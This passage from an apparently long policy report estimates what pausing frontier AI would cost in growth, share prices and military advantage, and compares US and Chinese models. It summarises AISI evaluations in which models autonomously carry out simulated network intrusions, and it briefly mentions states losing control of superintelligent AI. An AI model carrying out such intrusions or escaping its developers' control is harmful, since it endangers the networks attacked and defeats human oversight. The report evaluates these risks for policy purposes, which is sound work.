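Output in 2030 would be about $2.2 trillion lower in the modest scenario than in the substantial one, and about $10.3 trillion lower than in the extreme one. But a pause in frontier training wouldn't necessarily cause losses that large, because the scenarios differ in adoption as well as capability, and firms could keep adopting existing models during a pause. Between the modest and substantial scenarios, adoption doubles, while the share of tasks AI can do grows by only half.

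### Freezing the models but not their use

The same equations can roughly estimate the effect of a pause if capability is held fixed while adoption grows. According to Korinek and colleagues, AI affects about 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and people use it for about a tenth of that work. The table assumes that adoption still reaches 40% by 2030, as in the substantial scenario, but that AI raises productivity where people use it by only 42%, that scenario's starting value. It shows results for different assumptions about how many tasks existing models could eventually take on. For simplicity, it leaves out unemployment and research, which raises the result for the full substantial scenario from 8.3% to 8.9%.

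| Tasks within existing models' reach | GDP above the path without AI | Loss in 2030 compared with the full scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.7% | $1.7 trillion |
| 20% | 5.3% | $1.2 trillion |
| 30% | 8.2% | $0.2 trillion |

A freeze could therefore remove more than half of AI's contribution to output or less than a tenth of it. The 14% is probably too low, because it counts only tasks for which people already use Claude a good deal. The 2030 values of 20% to 50% span the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu also used. Those ratings describe language models from 2023, and the higher ones assume that someone builds additional software around the models. So reaching 30% may not require much new frontier training, though a rating of what a model could do is weaker evidence than work it has done.

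A freeze would cost much more in the extreme scenario. If existing models reached 14% of tasks and adoption were 60%, GDP would be about 8% above the path without AI, compared with 32% without a freeze. The loss would be about $8 trillion in 2030. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, which MIRI's treaty would try to prevent and Amodei would like to slow.

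These figures assume that no new frontier models follow those of mid-2026. A treaty that took effect in 2028 would leave states with better models and a smaller loss by 2030. The loss could keep growing after 2030. Korinek and colleagues end their estimates in that year largely because they don't model advances in robots.

Workers as a group would give up almost none of the $10.3 trillion. Total labour income in 2030 is 0.6% above the path without AI in the modest scenario and 0.5% above it in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, income from capital is 81% higher than without AI, knowledge workers' wages are 11.5% lower, other workers' wages are 34% higher, and unemployment reaches 11.9%. A government that cared mainly about wages and jobs might see preventing this scenario as a benefit of restraint, unless it expected to tax and redistribute the gains.

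### Why research adds so little in the model

AI hardly speeds up innovation in the model, even in the extreme scenario. The model uses the same kind of research equation as the section on transformative growth. In that equation, growth accelerates by itself if $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is below 1. Korinek and colleagues set $\beta$ at 2.86, based on historical evidence that each further gain takes much more research than the last.

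AI enters this equation only through the research budget, which is a share of GDP. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, the budget also grows by 5%. That raises TFP growth from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. In the extreme scenario, the budget ends up about a third larger. If it stayed that much larger, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% higher, but that would take decades. The gain by 2030 is only 0.6%.

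Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound". In their model, better ideas don't improve AI or let it automate more tasks, so the model leaves out the feedback that Davidson, Halperin and others study. Any gains from self-improving AI have to be included in the assumed values of $m$ and $a$. According to Anthropic, more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

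If AI speeds up AI research, a ban lasting decades could prevent growth that these scenarios leave out. A pause of a year or two before 2030 would mostly delay that growth.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how much growth people would expect from more capable AI. Karger, who works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 with researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, and the bank published it. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

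The survey described three levels of capability AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

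The table shows median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth. The overall forecasts include whatever chance people gave to each scenario.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
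| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists forecast that rapid AI progress would add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth in the late 2020s, relative to the overall forecast, making output about 4% larger after five years. By 2050, output would be 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. A pause that replaced rapid progress with slow progress would probably reduce output by slightly more than these differences, because the overall forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress.

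The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full forecasts of growth under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 1.2% to 6.4% a year for 2025–29. For 2045–49, the upper end rose to 8.4%. Some AI experts predicted growth well above 10%.

Economists most often attributed their low forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, but Karger and colleagues found that, for the long run, economists and other experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If so, a government that knew exactly which capabilities a treaty would prevent would still have only a vague idea of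 the lost growth.

The sample is a weakness. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for experience and region had little effect on the results. The answers also predate every model released since February 2026.

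### Adoption behind capability

Data on firms support the economists' point about slow adoption. In the US Census Bureau's surveys from late 2025, which Korinek and colleagues use, 18% of firms said they used AI. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use it more. Workers used generative AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms. A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little, so these figures overstate how much work AI does. The model therefore starts with adoption at 10%.

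Productivity data suggest that firms could gain much more from existing models. Trials and studies of leading firms found gains of about 35 to 57% on tasks where people used AI, while an estimate from conversations with Claude puts the possible gain at almost fivefold. If the higher estimate is right, firms have barely begun to benefit from the models they have. But a conversation doesn't include all the time people spend checking an answer or fitting it into the rest of their work, so the trials are probably a better guide to what a firm would gain today.

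Slow adoption makes a pause cheaper only if firms would keep adopting AI during it. Some firms may be holding back because their staff need training or their software is old, problems they could fix without newer models. Others may be waiting for AI that makes fewer mistakes, and a freeze would delay their adoption. The losses in the table for a freeze may be too low because they leave out any effect on adoption.

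Slow adoption also delays the loss. If firms typically take five years to put a new model to use, a two-year pause starting in 2028 would reduce GDP mostly from about 2033 onward. Discounting might make this later loss smaller, but a government that judged the policy by GDP during the pause would still underestimate it.

### A model of share prices

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modelled a pause to estimate how it would affect his shares and how strongly people would oppose it. In his scenario, an international agency limits large data centres for two years from the start of 2028, at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. AI capabilities then improve at a fifth of their unrestricted speed, and companies cut spending on training by 90%.

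In his central case, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, immediately falls 27.8%, losing about $20 trillion in market value. A year later the loss is 17.6%. Companies that develop frontier models lose 69% at first, chipmakers 56%, and the largest cloud companies 34%.

| Assumption | Fall in the S&P 500, low value | Central value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dependence (0.25, 0.5 or 0.8) | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
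| AI's importance to growth (0.4, 0.7 or 0.95) | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| Regulation after the pause (weak, moderate or aggressive) | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (1, 2 or 4 years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

McCluskey uses "training dependence" to mean how much of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training. This is close to the unknown share that a government would need to estimate, but he assumes its value. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the projected fall in share prices only a fifth smaller, partly because he expects investors to panic briefly. He projects that shares in companies outside AI would fall 12% at first and recover almost all of that within a year, even though a halt in training would do little to their business.

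In McCluskey's model, the length of the pause hardly matters because most of the lost revenue comes afterwards. He assumes that governments then let AI development resume under regulation that halves its unrestricted speed. AI companies lose about $1.8 trillion of revenue during the two-year pause, which is only 0.3% of the roughly $543 trillion (undiscounted) they lose over the whole period to 2040.

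In his model, a pause is expensive mainly because it leads to lasting regulation. Without a pause, AI revenue reaches about $200 trillion in 2040. With a pause, it would reach about $100 trillion if it grew at the unrestricted rates again from 2030, but it reaches $26 trillion under the regulation he assumes. A treaty with a credible end date and no such regulation afterwards would cost investors much less, while one that they expected governments to renew could cost more than its official length suggests.

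The revenue forecasts are also extremely high. McCluskey assumes that by 2028 investors will expect GDP growth without restrictions to reach 30% a year by 2040, and the forecast of $200 trillion is more than the world economy produces in a year today. The model's summary includes an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, over ten times the $72 trillion he assumes for the entire S&P 500. The $840 trillion figure can't be right, and it doesn't match the $20 trillion fall in the same summary. He calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary" and publishes the code so readers can change them.

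### Lost spending and lost productivity

A pause could reduce GDP immediately if companies stopped building data centres. This construction counts as output even if AI never makes anyone more productive. Adding all of this lost spending to the productivity losses above would overstate the total loss, because the workers and materials could be used to produce something else.

Estimates of how much AI investment adds to US growth vary widely. Bloomberg Economics attributes to it about half of the roughly 2% growth over the year before September 2026, or one percentage point, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts the contribution at 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third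 of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts the share at a third. The research firm Capital Economics estimates only 0.3 points for 2025 and about the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026).

Much of the difference probably comes from imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the foreign chips and servers that go into an American data centre. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. A halt to building would reduce both the investment and the imports, so the US would lose much less output than the size of the projects suggests.

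Data centres also compete with other projects. In the same quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while home building shrank by 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres squeezed out housing, while Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the decline to high mortgage rates. Both could be right if borrowing for AI has helped push rates up. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* adds that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. If fewer data centres were built, some of the workers building them could build houses or factories instead, though they would need time to switch.

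Capital Economics expects a pullback in AI investment to have a fairly small effect on US growth. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates a loss of about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The firm expects companies to finish projects already under way if demand for AI services stays firm. CBS News reports the firm's estimate that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would lower growth by about 0.1 points. If the effect is proportional, even halving that spending in a year would lower growth by only about half a point.

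Oxford Economics, another research firm, was more pessimistic in October 2025. In its scenario of a technology downturn, investment slowed and share prices fell together, cutting US growth to 0.8% in 2026 (Fortune, 2025). The effect is larger partly because falling share prices make households feel poorer and spend less. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics also thinks lower consumption could be the greatest drag if AI investment slows. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, believes rising share prices have so far supported demand more than AI investment has.

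If share values fell by McCluskey's $20 trillion, and Americans owned all the shares and spent three cents less for each dollar they lost, consumption would drop by $600 billion a year, or about 2% of GDP. The actual drop would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares, and smaller still if investors expected a quick recovery.

The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* recommends the usual response to a recession if AI investment collapses, with lower interest rates and aid to struggling families. If that worked, the fall in spending would cause a painful year or two and little permanent loss. But these measures couldn't replace the productivity lost because the agreement had prevented more capable models.

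Plan A would probably stop less construction than MIRI's treaty. AI investment may also fall without any treaty. Capital Economics forecasts slower growth in 2027 and a decline in 2028, the year McCluskey's pause begins.

### What share prices have done since September

Investors have already had to consider slower AI development. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX quickly supported him. According to NDTV, the debate helped end a tentative recovery in chip shares, leaving the main US index of chipmakers 19% below its June peak. But the index had doubled earlier in the year and had already fallen from that peak before the essay appeared. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, had dropped 11% between early June and late July. Investors were also worried about rising interest rates and cheaper Chinese models.

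In August, before the essay, Slok warned that the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as half if AI spending failed to pay off. Such a crash could happen without any limit on development. An agreement reached after the crash would destroy less market value, because investors would already expect lower profits than they do now.

Some investors also seem to worry that companies are spending too much. On October 29, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported disappointing results and higher capital spending, and its shares fell steeply. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 1.4% that day (The Ritz Herald, *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter*, 2026). The disappointing results may explain most of the decline. But if investors also objected to the spending, a treaty that limited the race to build could raise some AI companies' share prices while hurting the firms that sell them chips.

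## Whether a lead in AI brings lasting military superiority

Most claims about decisive military advantage are forecasts about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet. But existing models offer some evidence about how much a better model adds to an attack and how soon others can catch up. The best measurements are for cyberattacks, because testers can run the same attack many times with different models.

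### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, including mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to the next. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do the same.

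In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so Mythos's improvement could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

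These gains came from frontier models, so restraint would limit further ones. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a state six months ahead could automate tasks about 2.4 times as long as those its rival could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, though only six of the test tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. A freeze wouldn't stop all progress. Results were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a state could get more from its existing models by running them for longer.

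The simulation is much easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to a small network that has no active defenders or defensive software, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only about 19% of attacks would get past them, and a 60% success rate would drop to about 12%. That could be enough for a criminal who needs one success among many companies, but not for a general who has to disable one particular command network at a set time.

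Defenders can use the same models as attackers. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used frontier AI to scan the government's public code for unknown flaws and fix them. Once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, however good their model. The leader's advantage would probably last longest against power and water systems, where flaws take longer to fix.

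### Drones in Ukraine

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, has the most striking figures on AI in combat. They concern small attack drones that a pilot flies by video. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target and flips a switch, and software on the drone follows the target without a radio link. Russian jammers around valuable equipment often reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from farther away can fly through the jamming.

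CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from interviews rather than a trial. People at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, and companies that make drones have an interest in high numbers. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time without the guidance, and Kirichenko (2025) uses that range as the baseline for a rise to around 80%. The software therefore seems to make an ordinary pilot about five times as successful and a very good one about twice as successful. A strike counts as successful if the drone lands close to where the pilot wanted, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

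None of this needed a frontier model. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100. Developers train small models on small datasets and often start from free software. A team at Ukraine's defence ministry found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than one comprehensive model. MIRI's draft treaty leaves training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP unregulated, and training these small models almost certainly takes far less compute than that.

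Low adoption has limited the effect of AI guidance on Ukraine's drone strikes more than software quality has. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If all 2 million were attack drones, and strikes succeeded 15% of the time without guidance and 75% with it, fitting the existing software to half the drones would raise the average success rate from about 15% to 45%. Better software that raised the success rate of guided strikes to 90%, with adoption still at 0.5%, would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

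Russia is even stronger evidence that armies can do without frontier AI. The 2025 study found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia had probably fielded one, the V2U drone. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts for receiving an operator's commands, but enough computing power to choose targets. Russia keeps using the drone despite civilian casualties. Its developers adapt freely downloadable models from American, European and Chinese companies rather than trying to compete in frontier AI. More than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones came from US companies.

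Frontier models are more likely to matter in headquarters, where staff receive far more reports and intercepted messages than they can read. According to Foreign Affairs, the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform with AI tools for its employees, in December 2025. This is evidence of adoption but not of any effect in battle. There seem to be no public success rates, comparable to the drone figures, for frontier models in the military operations of 2026, so their value in combat is much harder to judge.

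### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Better drones and cyberattacks might help a state win a conventional war, but a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten to destroy its cities. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, considered whether AI could remove that threat. They think it probably won't. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, they explain that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear arsenal sharply limits what the US can force it to do.

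An attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. The table shows what this would physically require.

| Goal | What the attacker would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, large fleets of underwater drones, and weapons that can strike within minutes | Seawater blocks radar, and the attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment |
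| Destroy mobile launchers | Near-continuous radar coverage from space and fast, accurate missiles | Launchers keep moving and hide in tunnels, under bridges and under netting |
| Disable command networks | Access to warning and communication systems, or missiles that arrive before leaders can respond | One working channel may be enough to order retaliation |
| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit | Interceptors have cost far more than the missiles they stop |

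Submarines are the hardest targets because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes to find them. But a state would first have to put the sensors in place, some of them in waters the other side patrols. The other side could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine as decoys.

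The attacker must destroy almost all of the defender's submarines and mobile launchers, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines and a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. If these chances are independent, it destroys all the submarines 60% of the time, all the launchers 37% of the time, and everything only 22% of the time.

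Winter-Levy concedes that a temporary opportunity is possible. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. To disarm the Soviet Union, the US would still have had to destroy its other nuclear weapons at the same time.

### The cost of building the hardware

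Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacle has been cost rather than physics. He works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. Radar satellites could then detect the wakes of moving submarines in any weather. Satellites with lasers could find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface, though only under clear skies, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which he thinks could cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike first.

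Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28 to 48% of spending and administration another 21 or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51% of the original total, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects components to get cheaper too, citing a $100,000 navigation device whose parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. Electronics might get that much cheaper, but the argument is less convincing for fuel and metal.

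Missile defence would need an even larger saving. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, but the tenfold saving he forecasts would bring it only to $1 million, the same as the missile. Interceptors in low orbit also circle the Earth, so at any moment most would be out of range of any given launch site.

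Attacks on command networks require less construction, but Pimpale himself thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack an early-warning system outright. He expects AI to help attackers confuse or delay such a system. The AISI tests provide little evidence on this, since they begin with the attacker already inside the network.

AI could also strengthen the defender. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that it may help armies deceive each other more than it helps them see, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Leaders would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe without question an AI's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. The president could fully test that report only by starting a nuclear war.

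A lead in AI could make the leading state less safe before it brings any military advantage, because rivals may act dangerously if they fear a successful first strike, even if such a strike remains impossible. A 2018 RAND paper found that the main danger was AI encouraging people to take catastrophic risks, according to ScienceBlog's summary, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*. The retired US general John Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an enemy's ability to locate submarines could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. States that fear for their command systems may also cut the steps needed to launch, according to Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article.

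### Why inventors often lose a military lead

Other states have often made better use of a weapon than the state that invented it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using carriers more effectively. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Rivals quickly copy a cheap innovation that fits into existing units, but an expensive one that requires a new kind of organisation spreads slowly, and the inventor may itself fail to reorganise.

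AI guidance for drones is cheap and requires little reorganisation. Ukrainian soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. CSIS reports that each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Russia's strength has been absorbing new weapons. Bondar describes volunteers who build drones in garages, a state that pays to mass-produce the designs that work in battle, and private schools that start teaching new drone models sooner than the army does.

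Frontier AI is unusually expensive to train, but a finished model is a file, and a rival that steals it gets the capability without paying for the research. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have compared AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed warfare as it spread through whole economies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on Ding and Dafoe's work to argue that if AI improves gradually, a state can remain competitive without being at the frontier, because the leader's rivals will develop and adopt similar systems before it can pull too far ahead.

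AI that automates research might break this pattern by producing new weapons faster than rivals can copy the old ones. But a state that is a year ahead still has to build what it designs, even if AI speeds up military research as much as Aschenbrenner expects. If a satellite network takes four years to build, and the rival reaches the same design a year later and builds at the same speed, the leader has the only working network for one year. If both sides could build the network in one year, this period would start sooner but wouldn't last longer.

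The leader's advantage would last longer if its lead in AI kept growing, or if it used its year ahead to stop the rival from building. Automated research could widen the lead, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion about nuclear deterrence. The military case for racing therefore depends much more on a sudden jump in capability than on a modest lead.

### What the winner would face

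A sudden jump would also endanger the state that achieved it. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that rivals might therefore attack any such project before it was finished, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war. Better security would give rivals more reason to attack, because they could no longer keep up by stealing the model.

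A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Only a very rapid rise in capability would put one country so far ahead, and a rapid rise leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their own country, making a coup much easier. Americans who want to win the race to protect democracy could therefore end up losing their own. An authoritarian ruler might not see the loss of democracy as a drawback, so this danger probably lowers the value of winning more for the US than for China.

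From these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their printed payoffs don't quite match this description. Read in the usual way, they give a state 2 for holding back while its rival races and 1 for racing as well, so holding back would be best whatever the rival did. Swapping the payoffs for the cases in which only one state races gives the game they describe:

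| Payoff to this state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

$$10p>2p+(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above about 11%. A state could then hold back even while thinking that its rival would probably race. That is a remarkably low requirement, and it comes from the choice of payoffs.

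Another example in the same paper requires much more confidence that China is complying. The US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be safer only if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, which means the US would need to be over 90% confident that there was none, compared with 11% in the earlier example. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide high confidence because the necessary data centres would be too large to hide. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or use much less compute.

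Pimpale doubts that a leading state would sign a treaty, because he thinks only the lagging state would gain from it. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the leader would gain too, by avoiding an attack on its data centres and the risk of losing control of its AI. Their argument is weaker for AI that improves armies gradually, because rivals would have less reason to attack and the developer would have more time to make it safe. They don't expect a treaty to cover military AI in general, because inspectors could hardly tell it from civilian AI. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and automated cyberattacks.

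## What leading and trailing states each stand to lose

If the US and China paused frontier AI development on the same day, the US would lose the chance to extend its lead and the profits its firms would have earned from newer models. China would lose the chance to overtake the US, and a long agreement might keep it in second place, but it would also avoid falling further behind.

The game from the section on military losses, in which a state gains 10 by winning and loses 10 by losing, shows how much the leader's and the trailing state's losses from an agreement to stop can differ. Suppose again that the leader has a 70% chance of winning. If AI carried no risk, racing would be worth 4 to the leader and −4 to its rival, while stopping together would be worth zero to both. The leader would therefore lose 4 by signing and the trailing state would gain 4, so the trailing state should want the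 agreement even if AI is perfectly safe.

That assumes the two states agree about who is likely to win. If China thought it had a 55% chance of winning, it too would rather race whenever it put the risk below about 1%. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments could then refuse the same deal because each expects to win.

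Each state's losses also depend on the type of limit. A pause preserves the gap between the two states. A cap on capability lets the trailing state reach the same level, so a leader already at the cap would lose its whole lead, and its firms would have to compete with equally good products. Pacing is better for the leader than a cap. If both states advanced at half their former speed, a state six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's present position.

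### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Estimates of the gap differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In the table below, the average in months comes from Epoch AI. The Stanford University AI Index figure comes from Caixin Global (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate comes from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The October figure appeared in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The cyber scores come from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), and the two newest comparisons come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

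| Measure | Date | Chinese models' gap | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests | Since 2023 | Seven months on average, between 4 and 14 | The average hides large swings |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% | A percentage depends on the scale of the test |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May | One or two new models can move it |
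| Skill at cyberattacks | July 2026 | 32.2%, against 76.2% for top US models | One Chinese model against an average of unnamed US models |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% | A state newspaper has an interest in a small gap |
| Epoch AI on GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | Six to seven months | One model from each country |
| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 47 points against 65 | The index had just changed its tests |

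A gap of 3% sounds much smaller than one of seven months, but the two could describe nearly the same distance. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 on that index, so 8 points is only around 5%. (This isn't a comparison between countries, although many of the best open models are Chinese.)

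Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in months can also mislead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that companies release models at irregular intervals, so the gap depends on which two models you compare. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The Chinese model arrived nine months after the American model it beats and three months after the one it can't match. If American scores rose steadily between January and July, they passed 105 in April, which makes the gap six months. The blogger prefers this last method.

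Rankings also change fast. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by September, after four American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could now widen to nine months. The US has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have improved their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models aggressively. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

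The cyber scores probably matter most for military losses. A state that was 3% behind in general ability but less than half as good at breaking into networks would have more to lose from an agreement that froze those gaps than a state 3% behind in both. But the cyber study covers only one Chinese model, and its developer, Moonshot AI, has since released another.

Even an exact figure might not settle what the US would give up. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the AI governance researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian blames this on anxiety about China, which makes people seize on any sign that it is catching up.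 If that is right, a wider lead won't make restraint seem like a smaller loss to the US.

### Gan's agreement clock

How long could the leader stand still before its rival caught up? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, answers this with a model in which the trailing state advances in two ways. Its own research covers a certain distance each month. It also learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts, the time to catch up is

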